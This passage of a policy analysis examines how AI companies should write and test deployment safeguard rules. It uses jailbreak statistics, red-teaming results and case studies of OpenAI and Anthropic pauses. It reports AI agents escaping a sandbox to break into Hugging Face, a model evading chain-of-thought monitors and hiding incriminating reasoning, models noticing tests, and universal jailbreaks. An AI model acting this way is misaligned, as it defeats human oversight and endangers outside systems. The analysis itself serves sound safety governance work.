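If the rule does not list the permitted responses, a reviewer can choose a very weak one, such as a new warning in the terms of use. There are better responses short of a halt. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions at first to a group of testers. METR's template suggests that a company could send hacking requests to a less capable model when it has not checked the customer's identity. The rule can allow such measures but require them to meet the same threshold as the safeguard they replace.

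A condition for resuming prevents a halt from ending just because people lose interest in it. After the September incident, OpenAI planned to resume work once it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing, according to TechSpot. It planned to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

An earlier pause illustrates what evidence a company might use when deciding whether to resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal access to a long-running model after it took unwanted actions. OpenAI then added a new monitor and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This evidence is useful, but a company should expect a safeguard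 built in response to particular failures to catch those failures, so a test for resuming also needs to include new attacks.

### Overrides and amendments

If a rule has no override, the company that wrote it will eventually have to choose between following it to a foolish result and openly breaking it. Once the company has broken the rule for a good reason, it will find breaking it again easier. But if the override has no limits, the company can set the rule aside whenever it chooses.

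The new monitor for OpenAI's long-running model can pause a session, and the user can override the pause if the monitor was wrong. This makes sense for a single work session, where a false alarm delays one person's work. If the same rule applied to model releases, the product team could lift a halt on its own release. A rule for releases should therefore specify who signs an override, which reasons are allowed, when the company must publish those reasons, and when the override expires.

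Finally, the rule needs an amendment procedure, or the reviewer can lower the target to 95% just before the launch. The old target should still apply to any model the company has begun to test, and a looser target should take effect only after a delay.

### Operating limits at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have worked under detailed rules of this type for decades. Section 50.36 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires a reactor's license to include *limiting conditions for operation*, the lowest equipment performance levels required for safe operation. If a plant does not meet one of these conditions, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the license permits until the plant meets the condition.

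The Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors show how this works for emergency cooling, which relies on two redundant sets of pumps and valves called *trains*. If a train fails but the remaining equipment can still deliver the full flow of one train, the operator has 72 hours to repair it. If the operator misses that deadline, it has six more hours to shut the reactor down. The operator also has to show that the equipment works, so an overdue test generally counts as a failure, apart from a grace period for a test that the staff discover they have missed.

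The override is narrow. Under section 50.54(x), staff may depart from the license in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no adequate alternative within the license. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, and the licensee must notify the Commission within an hour. Lost revenue is not a permitted reason. To change the condition itself, the licensee normally has to apply to the Commission for a license amendment.

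An AI company could copy most of this structure, but the 72 hours would be hard to justify. The operator gets that time because a second train can do the whole job, and engineers know fairly well how often such equipment fails. A company's account monitors may fail along with its filter. A faulty filter can also attract people who want to exploit it, which a broken pump does not, and somebody who finds a jailbreak may publish it, so the first three days could be the most dangerous. Before release, there is no reason for a grace period.

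An AI company can also usually loosen its own rule without a regulator's approval.

### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Clinical trials leave more to judgment. Researchers often check the results several times during a trial, and each check is another chance to be misled by luck. If they check five times at the usual 5% significance level, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to differ from the placebo at least once.

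They therefore set a stopping boundary beforehand. Let Zₖ be the standardized difference between the two groups at the k-th of K equally spaced checks. Under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a common choice, the trial becomes a candidate for stopping if

|Zₖ| ≥ C√(K/k).

For five checks and an overall error rate of 5%, C is about 2.04. The difference must reach 4.56 at the first check but only 2.04 at the last, so the rule requires much stronger evidence early on.

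ICH E9, an international guideline on statistics in clinical trials, calls for researchers to describe their stopping guidelines before the first interim analysis. An independent committee then reviews the data and recommends to the sponsor whether to continue. The committee may depart from the stopping guidelines, and the sponsor makes the final decision.

Departing from a boundary can be wise. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, a drug for heart failure, an early difference in deaths crossed the boundary for benefit. The committee recommended continuing anyway, and by the end the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.055). If the trials had stopped early, doctors would have overestimated how many lives the drug saved.

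For a weak safeguard, though, the closer comparison is a boundary for harm. In 2002 the committee for a Women's Health Initiative trial of hormone therapy recommended stopping after the results for breast cancer crossed such a boundary. The committee also relied on a broader index of several outcomes, which suggested that the treatment did more harm than good.

AI companies have less reason than these committees to trust their own judgment. A trial committee can see how many participants have died or developed cancer. A company can't wait for biological attacks to accumulate, so it has to rely on a proxy such as a red team's success rate, and the people deciding to set that proxy aside have little other evidence. Trial committees are also supposed to be independent of the sponsor, whereas OpenAI's leadership appoints its own Safety Advisory Group. And unlike trial patients, the people endangered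 by a released model haven't consented.

### Three ways to build the rule

A company can choose how strongly a failed test determines what happens next. It can halt deployment automatically, halt by default but allow an override with published reasons, or hold a review with no default outcome.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI built to halt its research systems automatically and announced in November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Whenever the job needs output from the model, the software checks with Control Room whether it may continue. If the monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room cuts off the output within 35 seconds. If Control Room becomes unavailable, all requests fail. OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the shared software that runs the models because individual research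 programs change too often to be reliable.

An automatic halt suits this purpose because a false alarm does a researcher relatively little harm. But if a faulty test blocks a model's launch for six weeks, the company loses a lot of money and customers may lose a useful product, with no gain in safety.

OpenAI's promise to review safeguards that stop working after release is an example of a review with no default.

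The invented costs used earlier to compare rules and reviewers also help compare all three designs. A delay costs $200 million. Half the time the weak filter would cause an expected harm of $300 million, and half the time only $100 million. Suppose an override requires the reviewer to estimate the harm at less than $120 million, well below the cost of delay.

| Design | Average cost with an unbiased reviewer ($ million) | Average cost with a reviewer who halves the harm ($ million) |
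|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | 200 | 200 |
| Halt by default, override if estimated harm is below 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Review with no default | 150 | 200 |

In the dangerous case, the reviewer who halves the harm puts it at 150. If the review has no default, the company releases the model because 150 is less than the cost of delay. Under the stricter standard for an override, 150 is too high, and the halt stands. In the harmless case, both reviewers approve the override.

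The margin compensates only for moderate bias. A reviewer who counted a third of the harm would estimate it at 100 in the dangerous case and release the model every time. Published arguments and a second signature from someone with no stake in the launch are worth requiring because they may expose an estimate that is much too low.

A halt by default therefore looks like the best design for most releases, provided overrides stay rare. Overrides can become routine, as Mulloy's waivers did before the Challenger accident, and a product team that expects one has little reason to fix its filter. Publishing a full explanation of a weakness could also help attackers, so the company could give the technical details to the certifier and withhold them from the public.

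### A model clause and a vague one

METR's template has useful wording for the halt. A developer that finds a risk is unacceptable, or may soon be, will not proceed until further mitigations make the risk acceptable. If the model is already on the market, the developer "will restrict, withdraw, or recall the model as necessary". The developer must also repeat the risk assessment before going ahead.

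These verbs are firm, but "acceptable" and "as necessary" leave much to the reviewer's judgment. In the November version, METR cautions that the template is not state of the art and does not represent what METR would recommend in the absence of regulation.

The imaginary company could build on that wording. The figures in this draft are illustrative.

1. **Measure.** We measure the share of skilled attackers whom our protections, working together, stop from getting serious help with a biological weapon. Each attacker has 40 hours.
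2. **Threshold.** The share must be at least 99%.
3. **Evidence.** We agree on a test plan with the evaluator beforehand and report every attack. The results must show with 95% confidence that the share is at least 99%. We retest only after changing a protection, and we use new attackers. A pass lasts six months.
4. **Default.** If a result is missing, out of date or in dispute, we treat the protections as having failed.
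5. **Certifier.** An outside evaluator, whom the board's safety committee appoints, certifies the result.
6. **Deadline.** We do not release a model without a certificate. If credible evidence casts doubt on the protections of a released model, we block all biology questions within 24 hours. We withdraw the model after seven days unless the evaluator has certified its protections again.
7. **Responses.** After a failure, we halt or offer a restricted version whose protections have passed the same test. The seven-day block is the only exception.
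8. **Resuming.** A halt ends when the evaluator certifies a pass.
9. **Override.** The chief executive and the board's safety committee may jointly set a result aside if they find, in writing, that doing so lowers the risk to the public. Revenue, money already spent and competitors' releases are not grounds. We publish the reasons before the override takes effect, and it expires after 30 days.
10. **Amendment.** We publish every change with our reasons. A change that loosens this clause takes effect after 90 days and does not apply to a model that we have begun to test.

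A vague clause could cover the same subject in two sentences: "We will apply appropriate safeguards to models with advanced biological capabilities. If we find that the remaining risk is unacceptable, we may consider delaying or limiting deployment until we have sufficiently mitigated it." This sounds responsible, but in practice the two clauses lead to very different answers.

| Situation | Under the vague clause | Under the model clause |
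|---|---|---|
| The filter, the only protection, stops 96% of attackers | The company can call the risk acceptable and release the model | The company delays the release |
| An employee argues that account monitors make up the difference | The argument may be enough | The company tests the filter and monitors together and waits for a certificate |
| Somebody publishes a new jailbreak after release | The company can review the matter for as long as it likes | The company blocks biology questions within a day and withdraws the model after a week without a certificate |
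| A rival releases an equally capable model with no filter | The company can release, arguing that it adds little risk | The company still waits |
| Vaccine researchers urgently need the model during an epidemic | The company can give it to anyone it chooses | The company can use an override for 30 days, with published reasons |

The model clause may be too strict when a rival has no filter, but an exception for that case would bring back a competitor clause.

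The model clause also makes every release depend on the outside evaluator, who may be slow, overworked or wrong. The safety committee could appoint a second evaluator in advance to take over if the first is unavailable, but it should not let the company choose between them after seeing a result.

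## How can a test show that a safeguard has met or missed its threshold?

In December 2025, xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if it stayed within two numerical limits, a kind of rule that most frameworks lack. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, from a set xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It could lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions.

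xAI has since dropped both numbers. Under its current framework, in force since 30 June, xAI (2026) releases a model if it finds the risks acceptable, and the decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, the company still places the model below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge. Outsiders can't check this, because the framework gives no figures for those thresholds.

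xAI's 1-in-20 rule was unusual while it lasted. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies, including xAI, and none scored above 10% for quantitative thresholds on deployment safeguards. xAI's score seems harsh, since anyone with the queries could measure an answer rate.

But xAI had not specified whether the queries would include jailbreaks, as a critical LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter in front of that model missed 3% of restricted biology queries when testers asked them directly and 20% when they added a prompt injection, text meant to override the system's instructions. The model itself may have refused some of what the filter missed, so these are not answer rates for the whole system. Judged by the filter alone, the safeguard met the limit on direct queries, but its miss rate with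 prompt injections was four times the limit.

A numerical threshold can reveal a miss even when it is loose. In August 2025, a week after first publishing the two criteria, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied on 71.9% of the MASK questions, according to the LessWrong post. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) called the model low risk overall, but readers could still see that the MASK result exceeded the 50% limit.

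### What a hundred queries can prove

Most results are closer to the line than that. Suppose a company tests a safeguard with 100 independent queries and passes it if the system answers at most four. If the true answer rate is p, the chance of a pass is

Σ C(100, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to 4,

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of 100. A safeguard with a true rate of 4%, which is good enough, fails about 37% of the time. One with a true rate of 6%, which is not, passes about 28% of the time.

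A larger test reduces both error rates, to about 7% and 8% with 1,000 queries and a pass mark of 49 answers. However, no test can reliably distinguish safeguards just above the limit from those just below it. For example, MASK has 1,000 questions, and Grok 4.1 lied on 49% of them when it reasoned before answering. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would miss xAI's criterion, but it would still score 49% or lower about 27% of the time.

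The company can instead require the test to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the threshold. If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 trials without a failure are enough to show that the rate is below 1%. If the company allows one failure, it needs 473 trials.

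By this standard, the imaginary company's test of 200 attacks was large enough to show a failure but too small to show a pass. If its filter stopped 99% of attackers, eight or more of the 200 would get through in only about one test in a thousand, so the filter almost certainly missed its threshold. But even if the filter had stopped all 200, a failure rate of up to 1.5% would still have been plausible, and the threshold allows only 1%.

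To pass under the model clause, the company would need 299 attackers working 40 hours each, or about 12,000 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $1.2 million, far less than a delay costing $200 million. Finding enough people with the right skills may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

The strict standard also rejects many good safeguards. A filter that lets through one attack in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of stopping all 299 attacks in a test. With 2,000 attacks, the company could allow 12 failures, and the same filter would pass about 79% of the time. A company that has the burden of proof therefore has a reason to run large tests. Under the simpler pass mark, a company with a weak safeguard is more likely to pass a small test, because chance affects the result more.

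All these figures assume that the queries are independent, which they often aren't. A set of 100 might consist of 20 questions, each in five wordings, and a system that answers one wording will often answer the others. If m is the number of wordings per question and ρ is the correlation between their results, the 100 queries carry about as much information as 100/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 33.

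### Testing until the safeguard passes

The model clause allows a retest only after the company has changed a protection. The table shows the odds without that limit, assuming the company runs 100 new queries each time, keeps the pass mark at four answers and stops at the first pass.

| True answer rate | Passes one test | Passes at least one of three | Passes at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
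| 2% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 4% | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| 6% | 28% | 62% | 80% |
| 8% | 9% | 25% | 38% |

The company could allow five attempts if it tightened the pass mark to two answers per attempt. The 6% safeguard would then have about a 25% chance of passing at least once, slightly lower than its chance of passing a single test at the old mark.

Changing the test can have a similar effect, even if the change is an improvement. On MASK, Grok 4.1 had a dishonesty rate of 49%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK. By August xAI was using "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and Grok 4.6 scored 1.9% on it.

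The new grading is defensible. In one MASK question, from the discussion of the LessWrong post, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A false answer may show little more than that the model was playing its assigned role. But the three figures don't show how much of the fall came from more honest models and how much from the new scoring. A company that changes a test should run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both results.

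Test results can also depend on the model's settings. Microsoft's model catalog page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% for that model with reasoning, which met xAI's criterion, and 63% without it, which did not. A threshold should therefore apply to every mode that customers can use.

Ordinary mistakes also affect test results. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that its earlier refusal results covered only the English prompts, although the test set included six languages.

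### How the costs set the pass mark

Changing the pass mark makes one error less likely and the other more likely. If the company lowers it from four answers to two, it approves fewer bad safeguards but halts more deployments that have good ones. The right pass mark depends on how serious each error is.

Suppose a safeguard is either good, with an answer rate of 2%, or bad, with a rate of 8%, and that both are equally likely before the test. Halting with a good safeguard wastes $200 million. Releasing with a bad one costs an amount L, the expected harm minus whatever the company saves by not delaying. After the system answers x of the 100 queries, release is the better choice if

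P(x | bad) / P(x | good) < $200 million / L.

The left side is 4ˣ × (0.92/0.98)¹⁰⁰⁻ˣ. It comes to 0.59 for four answers, 0.14 for three, 0.03 for two, 0.008 for one and 0.002 for none.

| Cost of a wrong release (L) | Most answers that still justify release |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 4 |
| $2 billion | 2 |
| $20 billion | 1 |
| $200 billion | Even zero answers are not enough |

The best pass mark is four answers if the two errors cost the same, and two if a wrong release costs ten times as much. In the second case, changing the mark from four to two reduces the average cost of errors from $95 million to about $44 million. In the last row, no result from a test of this size could justify a release, so the company would need a larger test.

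L is an average, so a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster counts as $2 billion. Such estimates are rough, but every pass mark implies some ratio between the two costs. If a company publishes its ratio before running the test, outsiders can debate it while the company has no result to defend.

### Why a low answer rate may not mean a low risk

Even a precise answer rate applies only to the set of queries tested, and attackers can choose others. The main objection to xAI's biology criterion, made in the LessWrong post, is that resisting most attacks doesn't matter if a user can easily find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly any request. The user can then repeat that method every time.

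In xAI's tests, for example, Grok 4.5 gave forbidden help in 0.73% of standard jailbreak attempts and 1.5% of those in the public StrongREJECT set. Both rates are far below 1 in 20, yet the research group FAR.AI broke the model's safeguards for less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

Results also vary with the choice of attacks. Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on xAI's standard jailbreaks, with a failure rate of 0.04%, but worse on StrongREJECT, with a failure rate of 3.9%. Someone could cite the first result to argue that the safeguards had improved, or the second to argue that they had weakened.

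Test results also depend on the task. In chat, Grok 4.20 complied with at most 2% of harmful requests, even with jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out plainly malicious tasks such as fraud using tools, it complied with 30% without jailbreaks. If a company sells agents, testing only chat doesn't show whether its safeguards work in that product.

Queries also differ in severity. xAI's December framework listed several steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, at which its models should withhold detailed help. If a test has 20 queries on each of five steps and the model answers four, all on the same step, the overall rate is 4% but the rate for that step is 20%. If an attacker needs help with only that step, the 20% rate is the relevant one. The company could set a separate limit for each step, though it would need many more queries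 to test them all.

Extra layers of protection help much less if they fail together. The Grok 4.1 filter missed 20% of disguised biology queries. Suppose the model behind it would also answer 20% of them. If the two failures are independent, the system answers 4% and meets a 1-in-20 limit, but if the same queries get past both, it answers 20% and exceeds the limit.

*Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, an outside study by the biology software company LatchBio, found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than separate blocks. Other models in the study relied mostly on separate moderation. In both designs, one layer seems to provide most of the protection, so the others may add less than their number suggests.

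A model that refuses everything would score well on a test of refusals alone, so LatchBio measured both whether models refused disguised hazardous tasks and whether they completed routine biological work. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both measures. The same model had refused 100% of the dangerous biology queries in xAI's own test. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a perfect score on a company's own test doesn't guarantee a perfect score on an outside one.

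The LessWrong post argues that the honesty criterion had a deeper problem, because MASK measures whether a model will lie when instructed to support some conclusion, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals. More queries would make the MASK score more precise, but they would not fix this. A model with such goals might also recognize the test and behave well. In xAI's audit of Grok 4.20, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of cases, and xAI acknowledges that it could also recognize a test without mentioning it.

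### Measuring the attacker's effort

Some evaluators measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, because one good jailbreak can defeat a safeguard with a low failure rate. FAR.AI measures this difficulty in dollars. In 2026, it attacked four leading models under identical conditions. It broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The test gives only a minimum cost for breaking those two, because an attacker with more money or patience might still succeed.

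The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured safeguards by how long experts take to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. Safeguards had clearly improved, but the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

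Anthropic tested its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), filters trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, by offering outsiders a reward for a universal jailbreak, in this case one method that would make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours. But that version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical one and let the public attack it for a week. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and one found a universal jailbreak.

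The statistics are similar to those for queries. If testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, H hours without a discovery give 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/H. The first 3,000 hours therefore put the limit at one discovery per 1,000 hours. But a popular model has many users, and if real attackers spend a total of 10,000 hours on it, a rate at that limit would produce about ten universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's first result is also weak evidence about the second version, because the company had changed the filter.

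A threshold for effort could require that twenty specialists, working 150 hours each, find no universal jailbreak. This gives a clear pass or fail, and it reflects more closely than an answer rate how attackers work. It still needs a definition of "universal", such as success on eight of ten questions that the attackers have not seen. It also measures only the effort needed to find the first jailbreak. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker can use it with almost no effort, so the company also needs a limit on how long it takes to detect and repair a new one.

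### Getting a verdict from a safety case

No single test covers query rates, attacker effort, repair times and failures across several layers, but a safety case can combine evidence on all of them in one argument. According to Stelling and colleagues, the typical arguments in safety cases for advanced AI are that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that mitigations prevent harm even if it has the ability, and that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Once a model has reached a capability threshold for misuse, the company has to rely mainly on the second argument.

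A long argument rarely fails outright. Reviewers can find one part weak and another strong, and still judge the whole "adequate". Companies have done little to prevent this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their thresholds for the processes meant to show that a misaligned model is safe. Eight scored 0%, and the highest score was OpenAI's 50%. OpenAI lists five conditions, but they describe how the model should behave without specifying a measurable level.

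FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that is easier to check, consisting of defenses that developers already use. An outsider could mark each defense as present or absent. This standard would be useful because every weakness FAR.AI found in its tests belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defense. But checking that a defense is present doesn't measure how well it works, and a filter could pass this check while stopping only 96% of attackers.

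A better approach is to break the safety case into claims and state beforehand what would refute each one. The imaginary company's case might look like this, with illustrative figures.

| Claim | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| The protections together stop at least 99% of skilled attackers | More than one of 473 attackers succeeds |
| No single method defeats the protections on most questions | A red team finds one within 3,000 hours |
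| The company can repair a new jailbreak quickly | A repair takes more than 48 hours in an unannounced drill |
| The test attackers are as capable as realistic ones | Any of three outside specialists disagrees, voting before the results are known |

If any claim fails, the case fails. The first three rows can be assessed with little judgment once the company has fixed the definitions. The fourth depends entirely on judgment, but the vote gives a yes or no answer, and the specialists can't adjust their opinion of the red team to suit its results.

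This procedure gives a clear verdict but does not guarantee safety. If the company is 95% confident in each of four claims, and errors in the claims are independent, it should be only about 81% confident that all four are true. The case could also omit a route to harm that nobody has thought of, and testing the listed claims would not reveal it.

A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one. One working universal jailbreak refutes the second claim regardless of the rest of the document, whereas a pass means only that testers with a certain amount of skill and time did not refute the case. The 96% filter fails on the first row, so the company would have to change its protections and retest them before anyone needed to debate the other three rows.

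## What have companies done when their safeguards were not good enough?

The public record of halts is short and mostly concerns OpenAI between July and November 2026. Most of the details come from OpenAI itself. In the earliest good case, Anthropic followed a written rule and did not have to halt anything.

### Anthropic turns on its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4 did not show that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons, but they could no longer rule it out. As a precaution, Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters of the Constitutional Classifiers type. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without ASL-3 safeguards.

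Anthropic had written both the capability threshold and the matching safeguards into its policy beforehand, so this is probably the clearest example of an if-then commitment working as intended. It was also an easy case, because the filters were ready in time. Keeping the promise used some computing power and led to some questions being wrongly refused, but it apparently didn't delay the launch.

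The security side of ASL-3 is more troubling. The security standard had covered theft of the weights by employees. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, in which a changed footnote excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic was weakening the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. Stelling and colleagues warn about framework changes close to a deployment decision and cite the journalist Garrison Lovely, who reported that month on Anthropic and this launch.

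Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change. Trusted insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop, and the old wording may have promised more than any company could deliver. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its security would have met the old standard on 22 May. The model clause does not let a looser rule apply to an AI model already in testing, so it would have required Anthropic to determine whether its security met the old standard and report the result.

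### OpenAI stops training after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a hacking test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The monitoring that might have caught the escape was not running on the model being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported.

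The missing monitor might have made a large difference. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the escape. The agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours after that point, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

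OpenAI first responded by barring its most advanced models in the research clusters from any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

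These halts applied to research, and customers could keep using the models already on sale. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company moved its safety and alignment work into the secured environments first, so the research most useful for ending the halt had priority.

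OpenAI paused the work before it had written the conditions for resuming, and defined its stronger security requirements over the following weeks of the pause. For the largest run, it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not specify how it would measure that evidence or how much it needed. It restarted that run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

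In an emergency, it was reasonable to stop the run before working out a perfect rule. But the people who wanted the run to restart could influence the requirements for restarting it. OpenAI may have set a demanding standard, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or whether it chose one to fit what the engineers could finish by late August.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

While OpenAI was still repairing its research systems, it concluded on 6 August, after several days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It published that conclusion the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls and let the rest continue.

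By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. Its experts had told the model to attack a widely used browser, with no guidance beyond the goal. In 29 hours, the model developed a working attack against a version that turned out to lack some security protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an outside security lab, Irregular, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that result to argue that Astra was below the threshold, but did not.

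OpenAI identified two ways Astra might cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to attack a well-defended system, or the model could do something similar without authorization. The company strengthened its protections against both and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

The published evidence on misuse of Astra is better than for most releases. On OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters back up those refusals. OpenAI also ran an automated search for new jailbreaks, using an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time for one part of it. The search found some jailbreaks that got help with developing attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met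 OpenAI's severity criteria.

None of these figures comes with a target, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% met OpenAI's requirement for the model, if it had one, or what OpenAI required of the whole system, if anything. A target may exist, because OpenAI describes the card's safeguards section as a public summary of an internal report. Based on that report, the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

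The evidence about unauthorized actions is mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. The test gave models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim relies on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports this finding and notes that the institute's tests did not touch real systems. The two results can both be true because they come from different tasks, and together they suggest that Astra's good behavior did not extend to every situation.

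OpenAI itself moved some way toward that view. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. On 9 September, after customers had been using the model for six days, the company revised the system card to clarify how the tests related to the model's training and to say more about their limits, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

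The second layer of defense had also weakened in one respect. OpenAI monitors Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, for signs of misbehavior. Astra had more control over that reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that the findings came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring and that Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall.

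The monitor also has gaps in coverage. It runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from outside developers, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

### Who got Astra's strongest functions

OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers, with a program for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned ordinary users that false alarms could interrupt legitimate tasks unrelated to security.

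The restriction greatly reduced how often Astra built proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs demonstrating that a security flaw can be used in an attack. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for them with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such programs to tell which flaws are urgent, but attackers can also start from them. For people in the program, the filter therefore blocks almost none of these requests. The remaining safeguards are OpenAI's identity check, its monitoring of the account, and a requirement that individual members turn on stronger account security. Some limits still apply, since even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader set of advanced cyber tasks.

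Under the model clause's standard for interim measures, OpenAI should have tested the restricted version as severely as the general one. That would mean having testers apply for access under false identities or steal real members' accounts in a controlled exercise. The system card lists compromised accounts among the threats OpenAI considered, but gives no success rate for such attacks. The figures for Daybreak Blue measure how much useful work the program allows.

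### Did OpenAI halt development, as its framework required?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI did something similar, but not identical, in August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What a literal reading of the clause would require |
|---|---|---|
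| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work that fell below its new controls | Nothing yet, since OpenAI had not found that Astra was Critical |
| 18 August | Continued some Astra training and tests; kept many other jobs and the largest run on hold | Still nothing |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run, for future versions of Astra | Still nothing |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and described the safeguards it needs | A halt, which ends as soon as OpenAI has specified the safeguards |
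| 3 September | Released Astra | A finding that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |

In early August, OpenAI stopped some work because of a doubt, which was more than the clause required. Training and tests that met the new controls continued, so this was not a full halt. By the time the clause formally applied, OpenAI could say that it had already specified the safeguards, so the mandatory halt may have lasted no time at all.

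This seems to comply with the letter of the framework, and the precautions came early enough that the timing did little harm, but it sets a worrying precedent. The clause takes effect when the company declares a model Critical, and the company chooses when to do that. Another developer could keep a model in the "cannot rule out" category while its safeguards were unfinished, continue to train it, and declare it Critical only once they were ready, so that the halt never stopped any work. OpenAI could close this gap by starting the halt when it can no longer rule out the Critical level, which is roughly when it began to act in this case.

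The specification is also vague. For malicious use, the 1 September post calls for safeguards that "robustly prevent" people from using Astra to attack hardened systems. For unauthorized actions, it calls for "a very high standard for alignment" and the ability to detect and contain harmful behavior rapidly. OpenAI backs these phrases with test results and a description of its protections, but the phrases are not specific enough for an engineer to decide whether a filter passes. If phrases like these are enough to end a mandatory halt, a company could end one very quickly.

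### The September pause

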